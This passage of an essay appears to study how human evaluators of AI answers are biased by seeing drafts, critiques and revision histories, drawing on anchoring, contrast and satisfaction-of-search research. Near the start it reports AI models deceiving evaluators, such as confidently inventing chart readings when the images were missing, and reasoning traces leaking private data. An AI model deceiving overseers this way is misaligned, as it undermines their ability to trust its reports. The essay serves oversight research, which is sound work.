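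All of those answers were wrong, and an expert could have marked them wrong without reading the trace. The mention of a hint would help an evaluator who didn't know the subject, and anyone who wanted to know whether the model exploits leaked answers.

Some definitions of safety include what the model was thinking or doing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Under this definition, Y also depends on Z, so the derivation fails at its first step. If the paracetamol answer ended with "I checked this against NHS guidance", the truth of that claim would not affect how dangerous the dose is, but the evaluator would need the trace, or better, a log of the model's actions, to verify it.

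An evaluator can detect some deception without seeing the model's reasoning trace. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. An evaluator who could see that the image was missing would know that a confident reading of the chart was invented.

The trace itself can also be dangerous. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that, across four families of models, 3% to 49% of complete replies exposed protected personal information in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Turning on reasoning in one model, Qwen3 8B, reduced leaks in the final answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies then exposed the information in the reasoning, the answer or both. If users can read the trace, or the company stores it where others can, the trace is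 part of the output and someone has to check it separately. A leak in the trace does not make the final answer less safe.

### Can more information ever hurt?

It may seem that showing the draft can do no harm, since an evaluator who finds it useless can disregard it. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 supports this view. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, which depends on one inequality:

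Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here j is a possible action, k is a possible observation, and f(j, k) is the value of taking action j when k is observed, multiplied by the probability of observing k. On the left, the person looks first and picks the best action for each observation, while on the right they pick a single action without looking. Looking first is never worse on average, and it is better only if some observation would change the choice. In the invented example, the draft is useful for deciding whether to audit a version because it changes that decision, but it never changes a perfect judge's verdict on the answer.

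The theorem applies only when the observation takes little or no time and effort, and reading a long revision history takes more. The person must also have coherent preferences and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Philosophers dispute whether the theorem holds even for ideally rational people. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that it may be false, and *Can free evidence be bad?* concludes that it does not extend to people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities.

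Xu and colleagues prove that extra information never hurts on average, but their proof relies on the reader being able to ignore that information and judge as if it were absent. They call this "optional ignorance", and it is the condition that matters most for evaluators. Even when it holds, a reader can do worse in a particular case, as when an unsafe draft makes the reader suspect one of the 95 well-trained versions.

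People often fail to ignore what they have learned. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested real judges in 2005. Information such as a plaintiff's criminal record or a settlement demand influenced the judges' decisions even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. They did disregard some evidence, including evidence obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. A meta-analysis quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* found that inadmissible evidence also had a small but robust effect on jurors' verdicts after a judge had told them to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the effect was stronger if the judge gave no reason.

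These experiments are a loose analogue, because courts often exclude evidence that bears on the truth. A juror who uses it may be breaking a rule without getting the facts wrong. *Intentionally Biased* (Dietvorst and Uri, 2019) argues that people who use information they are supposed to ignore often do so on purpose. An evaluator may likewise feel that ignoring an alarming draft would be irresponsible, and they are right if they are judging the model.

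## Does a flawed first version drag down the judgement of the corrected one?

Suppose the revision of the paracetamol answer had fixed everything, so that the final answer warned about the cold remedy and gave the 4 g limit. An evaluator who has read the draft knows the model first recommended a dangerous dose. If that lowers their opinion of the corrected text, they will reject some sound answers, which will raise their false-alarm rate. This could be a form of anchoring, which psychologists have studied for fifty years.

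### How anchoring works

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

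People can also anchor on their own estimates. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order, presumably because the students multiplied the first few and guessed from there. The correct answer is 40,320. An evaluator who forms an opinion of a draft and then adjusts it to judge the final answer is in a similar position.

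Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was insufficient adjustment: people start at the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon. One possible reason is that they stop at the first value that seems acceptable. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, object that this can't explain why plausible anchors also work, since nobody needs to move away from a value that already seems acceptable. They propose a different mechanism, selective accessibility:

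1. The person considers whether the true value might equal the anchor.
2. To test this, they recall facts that would fit. Someone asked about 65% might think of how large Africa is.
3. Those facts are still fresh in their mind when they make their own estimate, and pull it towards the anchor.

In one experiment, people compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. Those given the higher price were then quicker to recognise words associated with expensive cars, such as "Mercedes".

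The two accounts describe different mistakes evaluators could make. Under insufficient adjustment, they would form a low opinion of the draft and not raise it enough after the correction. Under selective accessibility, the draft would make them think of reasons the answer might be dangerous, and they would read the final answer with those reasons in mind. Thinking harder might not help them then, because their thinking could itself be one-sided.

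Both accounts are disputed. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues could not confirm this in four studies with 898 people, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They also cite Harris and colleagues, who failed to replicate a key result behind selective accessibility. But Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) defend both mechanisms with evidence from eye movements in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*.

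### Are experts immune?

Mussweiler and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which Northcraft and Neale gave estate agents a ten-page booklet about a house and asked them to estimate its value. The listing price in the booklet was above the appraised value for some agents ($83,900, for example) and below it for others ($65,900). The agents' estimates moved towards whichever price they had seen. This may be reasonable, since a listing price is usually some evidence about a house.

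The same behaviour is harder to defend in criminal sentencing. Englich and Mussweiler gave trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience the file of a rape case and a sentencing demand from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. Judges who considered a 34-month demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a 12-month demand.

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested sentencing demands that carried no information. Englich describes the experiments in *Blind or Biased?* (2006). In one, practising judges and prosecutors read about a woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time, along with a demand for three or nine months on probation. The instructions said the number was random, but the higher demand still led to higher sentences. In another, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves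 by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. 79% of them said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it still influenced their sentences. Across this research programme, experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their verdicts.

An instruction to disregard the draft may therefore achieve little. But a judge sentencing a shoplifter has to estimate, because no single sentence is correct, whereas a pharmacist knows that the limit for paracetamol is 4 g. Expertise probably protects evaluators from the draft's influence much more when they already know the answer than when they have to weigh things up.

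### How well the effect has held up

Anchoring has survived psychology's replication crisis better than many other findings. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated consistently, including anchoring, which they tested with a task from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. This effect is large, even after corrections for unpublished failures.

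The effect varies widely around this average. It is smaller, or absent, when the anchor is random, when people come across it in passing, or when it concerns a different quantity from the one they are estimating. An earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds that people who know more about the subject are less susceptible, and reports a new study of 1,968 people that supports this. When people were paid for accuracy, the effect was smaller in the published experiments but not in the new study.

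A draft meets several of the conditions for a strong anchoring effect, because it isn't random, it concerns the same question as the final answer, and the evaluator reads it deliberately. But evaluators usually rate a text rather than estimate a number. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that results are much less consistent when people state how much they would pay for something, which is closer to a rating. Anchoring disappeared in two of Röseler and colleagues' four studies, where participants answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. A "safe" or "unsafe" verdict is also a choice between two options, so it may be less vulnerable to anchoring than a score out of ten.

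A company could not easily avoid the problem by hiring people who resist anchors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found no dependable way to measure a person's susceptibility.

Almost all of this research uses numbers, but a draft is a text that may also contain numbers. Those numbers and the evaluator's opinion of the text could bias the final judgement in opposite directions. Suppose the draft gives a dose of 6 g, the final answer gives 5 g, and the evaluator doesn't know the safe limit. If the 6 g acts as an anchor, it will raise their guess at the limit, and they may accept 5 g. If they instead anchor on their low opinion of the draft, they will judge the final answer too harshly. A bad draft might also make the final answer look good by comparison (a contrast effect). Experiments with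 wheels and dice can't show which influence would be stronger.

### A trial with a corrected paper

The closest analogue to the missing experiment comes from academic peer review. At many computer science conferences, reviewers can change their scores after authors reply to their reviews, but they rarely do. At one large conference in 2016, fewer than 10% of reviews changed in score. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) examined whether reviewers were anchored to their first scores.

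They recruited 108 researchers who had a doctorate or were studying for one, and asked each to review the same invented paper, about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. The paper's main result was in an animated figure. The trial worked as follows:

1. The 54 people in the control group saw the working animation, in which the tool raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale.
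2. The other 54 saw the animation frozen on its first frame, where the score reached only 2.23. They reviewed the paper on that basis.
3. The review form asked for comments on the animated figures, and these participants normally replied that they had seen none. The experimenter pretended to be puzzled, secretly put the working version online and asked them to reload the page.
4. They saw the full result and could change any part of their review.

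Participants believed the researchers were studying the use of new media in papers. Both groups ended up with the same paper, but only one group had seen a worse version first. That group's revised scores should match the control group's if people adjust fully, and be lower if they are anchored.

Liu and colleagues compared the groups with a statistic called A, the probability that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group. Ties count as half:

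A = [number of pairs with C > R + ½ × number of pairs with C = R] / (total number of pairs)

Here C is a control score and R is a score from the other group. If the C scores were 6 and 7 and the R scores were 5 and 6, there would be four pairs. C is higher in three and equal in one, which counts as half, so A = 3.5/4 = 0.875. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to score higher. With 54 people in each group, the trial had 2,916 pairs.

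The table shows two of the scores. Overall ranges from 1 to 10. Evaluation ranges from 1 to 4 and rates how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the expected direction.

| Scores compared with the control group | Mean | Control mean | A | 95% interval for A | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
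| Overall, before the correction | 5.52 | 6.04 | 0.59 | 0.48–0.69 | 0.058 |
| Evaluation, before the correction | 1.91 | 2.35 | 0.64 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.0096 |
| Overall, after the correction | 5.91 | 6.04 | 0.50 | 0.40–0.61 | 0.61 |
| Evaluation, after the correction | 2.39 | 2.35 | 0.49 | 0.38–0.59 | 0.61 |

The frozen figure lowered the first scores, clearly for Evaluation and less certainly for Overall. After the correction, Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. The mean Evaluation score rose slightly above the control group's, and the mean Overall score closed about three-quarters of the gap.

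More than half of the participants changed no score, and only 15 of the 54 changed their Overall score. The comparison with the control group suggests that many reviewers had given the weak version the same score they would have given the strong one, rather than being stubborn. A company whose evaluators stick to their first ratings therefore could not conclude from this alone that they were anchored.

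### What the null result leaves open

These results do not rule out anchoring. The interval for the gap in revised Overall scores extends to 0.61, so it includes a gap as large as the one before the correction (0.59). The interval for the Evaluation scores ends at 0.59, which excludes a gap as large as the original 0.64 but not a smaller one.

The trial was too small to rule out anchoring. Liu and colleagues had aimed to detect a difference of 0.25 points in the Overall score, but reviewers disagreed more than expected. Given the variation they observed, a standard calculation gives a trial of this size an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points. The frozen figure had lowered the Overall score by only 0.5 points, so the test could easily have missed anchoring even if no reviewer had adjusted their score at all.

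Seeing the flawed version first may also affect less confident reviewers more. Among the 41 people in each group who reported at least fair confidence, the mean Overall score after the correction was 6.00 in both groups. Among the 13 in each group who were less confident, it was 5.62 for those who had first seen the frozen figure and 6.15 for the control group. Thirteen people per group are far too few to settle the matter, and Liu and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. The pattern fits the finding that knowledge weakens anchoring and, if real, would be a concern for evaluators who don't know the subject of the answers they judge.

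Two features of the trial could have made anchoring weaker than it would be in practice. Unlike at a real conference, fellow reviewers and senior committee members could not see the first reviews, so participants had less reason to defend their original position. Some participants were also unsure whether even the larger improvement was impressive, which would weaken any effect of the figure. However, participants had committed themselves to a score for the first version, which could have made anchoring stronger than it would be for someone who only reads a draft.

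### Whose mistake was it?

Liu and colleagues used the frozen figure to avoid what they call the "author mistake" confounder. A reviewer may adjust fully to a corrected paper but still lower its score on purpose, to penalise the authors for having made a serious error. They wanted to measure opinions of the paper alone, so they made the fault look like a technical error for which the authors were not to blame.

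The same model writes the draft and the final answer, so an evaluator who reads the 6 g in the draft learns something that counts against the model. The participants in the trial learned nothing like that about the authors, so the null result may not carry over. Even if evaluators adjust perfectly to the corrected text, they may mark it down because they distrust the model that wrote it.

Another peer-review experiment suggests that knowing a paper was previously rejected can lower the scores reviewers give it. For *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues recruited reviewers, mostly master's students, junior doctoral students and recent graduates of leading American universities. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished machine-learning papers in the hope of being invited to review for ICML, a major conference in the field. Every paper had a short checklist on its first page,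 which for a randomly chosen half of the reviewers included a statement that NeurIPS, another major conference, had rejected the paper the year before.

The analysis covers 133 reviews, 65 from people who saw the statement and 68 from people who did not. Those who saw it gave an Overall score 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). On five-point scales, they also scored the papers 0.46 points lower for quality, 0.44 for clarity and 0.36 for significance. The difference in originality was smaller and could have been chance. Reviewers who saw the statement were no less confident in their scores.

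Stelmakh and colleagues also report A, calculated the other way round. A reviewer who knew of the rejection had a 42% chance of giving a higher score than one who did not, so the uninformed reviewer had a 58% chance, almost the same as the 0.59 for the Overall score before the correction in Liu and colleagues' trial. One line about an earlier rejection lowered scores about as much as replacing a paper's main result with a much weaker one. Both figures are imprecise and come from different papers and reviewers, but the penalty was clearly not trivial.

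The experiment differs from showing an overseer an AI's draft. The reviewers learned that others had rejected the paper, but they saw no earlier version, reviews or list of changes. They may have anchored on the rejection, deferred to more experienced reviewers or looked for faults that would justify the earlier decision, and the data can't separate these explanations. An evaluator with the revision history can see what was wrong and whether the model fixed it, which might reduce the penalty. The reviewers were also novices, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn against assuming that senior reviewers would behave the same way.

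Researchers worry about such penalties. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine-learning conferences for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*. Of the respondents, 41% ranked bias against resubmitted papers as the most important of five possible effects of publishing rejected papers and their reviews. Only 27% wanted conferences to release rejected manuscripts, while more than 80% supported releasing reviews of accepted papers. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how large the bias is.

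### When is the penalty reasonable?

Stelmakh and colleagues randomly chose which reviewers saw the statement, so within the experiment it contained no information about the papers. The reviewers could not know that, and if they believed the statement, they had some reason to lower their expectations.

An invented example shows how far. Suppose that 30% of papers deserve acceptance, and that conferences reject half of these and 90% of the rest. The probability that a rejected paper deserved acceptance is then

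(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.19

A reviewer who has not yet read the paper should lower their estimate from 30% to 19%. After reading it, they should rely on the rejection less, because they can see much of what the earlier reviewers saw. A perfect reviewer would ignore the rejection. A reviewer who marks the paper down for the flaw that caused the rejection, and then again for having been rejected, counts the same evidence twice.

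Stelmakh and colleagues don't take a position on whether the penalty is desirable. Some authors resubmit weak papers unchanged, and reviewers who know a paper is one of these can spend their time on others. But conferences also reject strong papers by chance, and unconventional work is harder to get accepted than most, so a penalty would punish some authors twice.

For AI answers, the relevant question is how often a final answer is wrong after a wrong draft. Stav and colleagues' experiments on self-correction, in which models revised their answers without outside feedback, make it possible to calculate this:

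| Questions | Model | Final answer wrong after a wrong draft | Final answer wrong after a right draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 0% |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 38% |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88% | 77% |
| Expert, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 27% |

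In every row, a wrong draft makes a wrong final answer more likely, often by a large margin. An evaluator who knew that the draft was wrong and could not check the final answer would be right to trust it less. But this may not apply to an evaluator who sees that the model has replaced the faulty part, because the wrong final answers include cases in which the model simply repeated its mistake. The questions also had short answers that were either right or wrong, whereas medical advice can be partly right and partly wrong.

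The evaluator can look up the 4 g limit given in the corrected paracetamol answer. Once they have confirmed it, the 6 g in the draft is no longer a reason to doubt the dose, and marking the answer down for it would be bias. The draft is still a reason to doubt anything they have not checked, such as whether the advice suits someone with liver disease. Such doubt can be useful, as the original final answer, which kept the 6 g, shows. The model had overlooked both the duplicated ingredient and the overdose, so an evaluator who responded to the first by checking the rest of the answer would have caught the second.

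## Does a visible correction make the final answer look safer than it is?

An evaluator who reads the revision history of the original paracetamol answer sees that the model caught a dangerous mistake, the duplicated ingredient. The final answer still allows 6 g a day, but the evaluator may be relieved by the correction and judge the answer more favorably than they would have without seeing the draft. Such relief would lead evaluators to accept flawed answers, whereas anchoring on a bad draft would lead them to reject sound ones.

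A visible correction could in several ways make the final answer look safer than it is. Some raise people's opinion of the answer, or of the model that wrote it, while others make people overlook faults.

### Looking good by comparison

Hartzmark and Shue (2017), in *A Tough Act to Follow*, looked for contrast effects (judgements pushed away from something seen earlier) in the American stock market. Companies announce their earnings every quarter, and the "surprise" is the difference between those earnings and analysts' forecasts. They tested whether investors' reaction to a company's surprise also depended on the surprises that other large companies had announced the day before. Companies usually set their announcement dates weeks ahead, so whether a company's announcement follows good or bad news is largely a matter of luck.

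For the same news, a company's return was 0.53 percentage points lower when the previous day's surprises were in the best tenth than when they were in the worst tenth. Surprises from two or three days earlier had no significant effect. The distortion reversed over the next 50 trading days, which suggests that investors had made a mistake rather than learned something useful from the earlier news.

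Investors made the mistake only after a company had announced its own earnings. Hartzmark and Shue therefore call it an error of perception. The same news impressed investors less after a good day, but they had not expected it to be worse.

Speed daters behave similarly. *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions* (Bhargava and Fisman, 2014) reports that they were less likely to say yes to someone if the previous partner had been attractive. Only recent partners mattered, and almost all of the effect came from men. Bhargava's 2012 version of the paper also reports that the effect was strongest for moderately attractive partners and weakened somewhat with experience. Written profiles can produce a contrast too. Scientific American describes an experiment in which people read two dating profiles and found a nice but unattractive person much more appealing after reading about someone who seemed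 uncaring.

If drafts work the same way, a bad draft will make the final answer look better than it is, especially when the answer is borderline. The evaluator usually reads the answer right after the draft, which also makes a contrast effect more likely. But the companies were separate from one another, as were the dates, whereas a draft is an earlier version of the answer being judged and often shares most of its text.

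Stock market investors saw each day's news as slightly worse when the previous day's news had been good, whether the new news was good or bad. A similar effect in an evaluator would make both sound and flawed final answers look slightly better after a bad draft. Suppose an evaluator flags 70% of flawed answers and 30% of sound ones. If seeing bad drafts raised c (the reluctance to flag) by 0.25, the evaluator would flag 61% of the flawed answers and 22% of the sound ones. Their ability to tell the two apart, d′, would not change.

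### Towards the draft or away from it?

Anchoring and contrast predict opposite errors from the same draft, and research on faces may help show which to expect. Experimenters typically ask participants to rate every face they see, which makes it hard to separate the influence of the previous face from that of the previous rating. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a 2021 British study in which participants looked at the previous face without rating it, then rated the current one. Their ratings moved away from the attractiveness of the earlier face, and the article suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on whether people judge the first item or only view it.

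By that reasoning, an evaluator who reads the draft as background would be more prone to contrast than one who must score it first. But one study of faces is limited evidence for this. In Liu and colleagues' trial, the reviewers scored the weaker version of the paper first, and the trial found no clear shift in either direction.

How evaluators use the draft probably matters too. Those who treat it as evidence about the final answer ("this model gets doses wrong") are likely to rate that answer lower, while those who treat it as a standard of comparison ("at least it noticed the cold remedy") are likely to rate it higher. An experiment that included both kinds of evaluator could find no average effect because their biases cancelled out.

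### Credit for admitting a mistake

A visible correction may also improve people's opinion of the model. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, built a friendly chatbot called Drew and recruited 120 people to talk to it for about 15 minutes:

1. Drew made small talk about such things as favourite dishes.
2. In a conversation about health, Drew made a false statement, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how far they believed it.
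3. Drew and the participant made more small talk.
4. A correction followed. For one group it came from Drew, for another from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and for the third from a web page.

Participants then rated Drew on seven-point scales. The last column shows how far their belief in the false statement fell, also on a seven-point scale.

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief |
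|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well, but participants thought more highly of Drew when it had corrected itself. Some took the correction as a sign of honesty. One wrote that checking its own statements "makes him appear more honest". Others thought Drew had learned something, and one said it "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". In the web-page group, by contrast, one participant called the false information "a huge hit to my confidence".

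Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility. The experiment can't quite show this, because Drew made a mistake in every group and the mistake was always corrected. Drew may have lost credibility in all three groups, but less in one. The groups were also small, and judging from the statistical tests, the analysis covered about 102 of the 120 people. An experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues, which Sen and Lee cite, gives some support to a stronger claim. In it, people rated agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than agents that made none.

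The participants were judging Drew itself, and Sen and Lee did not test whether those who trusted it more would also believe its next false statement. The experiment therefore gives reason to expect higher ratings, but it doesn't show how the hit rate would change. The participants had also already heard the false claim as a finished answer, whereas an evaluator reading a draft in a revision history knows that the model replaced it before any user saw it. The evaluator might give the model even more credit for that.

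### Was the trust deserved?

Sen and Lee had chosen the false statement in advance and arranged for the correction in every group, so the participants were wrong to infer that Drew had learned something, though the inference was natural. A real model that corrects a draft has at least made the correction itself, but what an evaluator can infer from it about the rest of the answer depends on what the evaluator is uncertain about.

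In an invented example, a draft can contain two faults, an ingredient error and a dose error. The evaluator sees from the history that the model fixed an ingredient error, and wants to know how likely a dose error is to remain.

In the first version, the questions differ in difficulty. Each fault occurs 10% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the other half. The model catches half of its faults whatever the difficulty. In the second version, each fault occurs 25% of the time on every question, but the evaluator doesn't know whether the model catches 80% of its faults or 20%, and the two are equally likely. Apart from these differences, the faults and the checks are independent.

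| What the evaluator is unsure of | Dose error remains, after a visible ingredient fix | Dose error remains, after no such fix |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the question is | 17% | 12% |
| How well the model checks its work | 8% | 13% |

A visible correction is a bad sign when the overseer doesn't know how hard the question is, because it suggests that the model makes many mistakes on it, but a good sign when the overseer doesn't know how well the model checks its work. A member of the public trying an unfamiliar chatbot knows little about how well it checks, and might reasonably trust it more after a correction. A company that has read thousands of answers from one model already knows roughly how well it checks, so its evaluators should usually treat a visible correction as a reason to look harder. Stav and colleagues' data on self-correction fit this view, because wrong final answers were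 more common after wrong drafts, though the data concern single answers and not second faults.

### One fault found, another missed

Even an evaluator who doesn't particularly trust the model may overlook the 6 g because the history has drawn their attention elsewhere. Radiologists have studied a similar problem, which they call satisfaction of search, since the 1960s. Someone who has found one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss another. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) say in their review of this research, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, that it can account for up to a third of certain reading errors.

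They describe three explanations, each of which has a counterpart in the paracetamol case:

- **Satisfaction:** the searcher feels that the job is done and stops too early. The evaluator sees that the answer had a dangerous fault, sees that the model fixed it, and moves on.
- **Perceptual set:** the searcher starts looking for more of the same. The evaluator checks for other clashes between medicines and pays little attention to the dose.
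- **Resource depletion:** the first find takes up attention and memory. The evaluator is still thinking about the cold remedy when they reach the figure of 6 g.

Experiments compare how often people find a target when it is alone with how often they find the same target when another is present. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023), people looked for lesions in simulated breast images. In *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), people looked for faint faces, some easy to see and some hard, hidden in photographs of forests, and were asked to spend about 30 seconds on each picture.

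| Task | Searchers | Target found when alone | Target found when there was another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mammograms | 34 experienced, 42 novices | 52.2% | 29.6% |
| Hard faces in forests | 60 novices | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| Hard faces in forests | 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

Experience did not reduce the overall effect in the mammograms, but it changed which second lesions people found. Novices found 36.7% of second lesions that were like the first and 18.9% of those that were different, while experienced searchers found about 29% to 30% of each kind.

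The size of the effect depends on how it is measured. People tend to find the easier target first, so the remaining one is harder on average, and a simple comparison exaggerates the loss. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this and showed that novices who had found an easy face went on to find the hard one 46.2% of the time, compared with the 55.4% expected if the first find made no difference.

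Their results also support the oldest explanation. Novices who missed the hard face gave up after 12.8 seconds of searching if they had found an easy one, and after 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. Novices who generally kept searching longer after a first find missed fewer hard faces.

### The weaker replications

Much of the early research used chest X-rays, which have given less consistent results. The usual experiment shows radiologists the same X-ray twice, once with a simulated nodule (a small round spot) and once without, and measures how well they detect other abnormalities. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and Krupinski found that the nodule had no significant effect on detection accuracy (p = 0.93), but made radiologists much more reluctant to report the other abnormalities. The radiologists spent just as long on the images with the nodule, so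 stopping early can't explain this reluctance. When Berbaum and Krupinski reanalysed the early experiments, they found a loss of accuracy and also a similar reluctance, which the original analyses had missed. They don't know why the effect has changed.

In the older experiments, evaluators were both worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones (a lower d′ in signal detection theory) and more reluctant to flag answers (a higher c). In the newer experiment, they were only more reluctant. Either change lets more flawed answers through, but a reluctant evaluator may only need encouragement to flag more, while one who has lost accuracy needs help seeing the fault.

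Researchers have tried remedies on radiologists, with discouraging results. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, 20 radiologists used a spoken checklist, but the added nodule still made them reluctant to report other abnormalities. Thinking aloud may work better. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, accuracy did not fall among 20 observers who described what they were looking at.

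The experimental setup in Berbaum and Caldwell's *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* comes closest to a critique. Their software pointed out the nodule to the radiologist, always correctly, as a critique points out a fault to an evaluator. The prompts did not counteract satisfaction of search, and there were signs that they made the radiologists even more reluctant to report anything else.

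Missing a second fault could have worse consequences when reading a revision history than when reading an X-ray. A radiologist who finds one tumour and misses another will still report that the patient is ill, just as an evaluator who finds one uncorrected fault and misses another will still reject the answer. But if the model has already repaired the fault the evaluator noticed, missing the other leads the evaluator to approve a faulty answer, such as the paracetamol answer with its 6 g limit.

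The repair might also help the evaluator find other errors. Adamo and colleagues report that people miss fewer second targets if the first disappears once they have found it. The ingredient error is gone from the final answer but remains in the draft and the critique, so an evaluator who keeps all three texts open may not benefit.

### Do comments on code distract reviewers?

Reading a text for errors may differ from searching a picture such as an X-ray or a forest scene. Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this with 85 software developers, most of them experienced. Each developer reviewed one of two short programs, each with three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers then recorded who found the other two bugs.

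In one program, the comment was about a missing value that could cause a crash, a problem reviewers seldom check for. In the other, it was about an unusual input that produced a wrong result.

| Subject of the comment | Same kind of bug found, with comment | Same kind, no comment | Different kind found, with comment | Different kind, no comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
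| Unusual input | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about the missing value made reviewers far more likely to find the other missing-value bug. No other difference was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues had expected the comments to distract people from the remaining bug, but concluded that they act as reminders.

The evidence that a comment works as a reminder is more convincing than the evidence that it doesn't distract. Across both programs, 63% of participants who saw a comment found the different bug, compared with 71% of those who saw none. Satisfaction of search predicts a difference in this direction, but the experiment was too small to confirm or rule out the effect. For the first program, the 95% interval for the odds of finding the different bug with a comment runs from about a tenth of the odds without one to twice those odds.

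The bug that the comment described was also still in the code, so reviewers had no reason to think anyone had fixed it. In the paracetamol case, the critique might remind the evaluator to check for other medicines that don't mix, just as the comment about the missing value reminded reviewers to check for similar bugs, but nothing in it would remind the evaluator to check the dose.

### Polish

Revision often improves an answer's wording and layout as well as its content, and a well-presented text can look more reliable than it is. Atlassian, a workplace software company, tested this by having 903 office workers review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use the new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests.

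One group read rough notes, another read a version that AI had polished, and a third read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. Compared with readers of the rough notes, readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second. They were also 18% less willing to offer criticism and 2.5 times as likely to consider the document highly finalised. They spent 62% more time on it, so they had not skimmed it.

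With the label, the share of reviewers who thought the proposal was highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and willingness to criticise returned to the level for the rough notes. Atlassian says that this "almost entirely negates" the effect of polish, but doesn't report how many flaws the third group found. The label also came with a request for feedback, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Atlassian ran the study itself and published it as an article on its website, and a language model classified the reviewers' written answers. The polish had little effect on managers and workers aged 46 or over, so it might have little effect on trained evaluators too.

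Nobody in the experiment saw two versions of the proposal. The results suggest that a fluent final answer can hide flaws even from someone who has never seen the draft, and that people look less critically at work they believe is finished. A revision history might encourage the belief that the work is finished by presenting the answer as the last of several improved versions. It might also weaken that belief if a rough draft with obvious mistakes reminds the evaluator how the answer began.

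### Higher ratings or missed faults?

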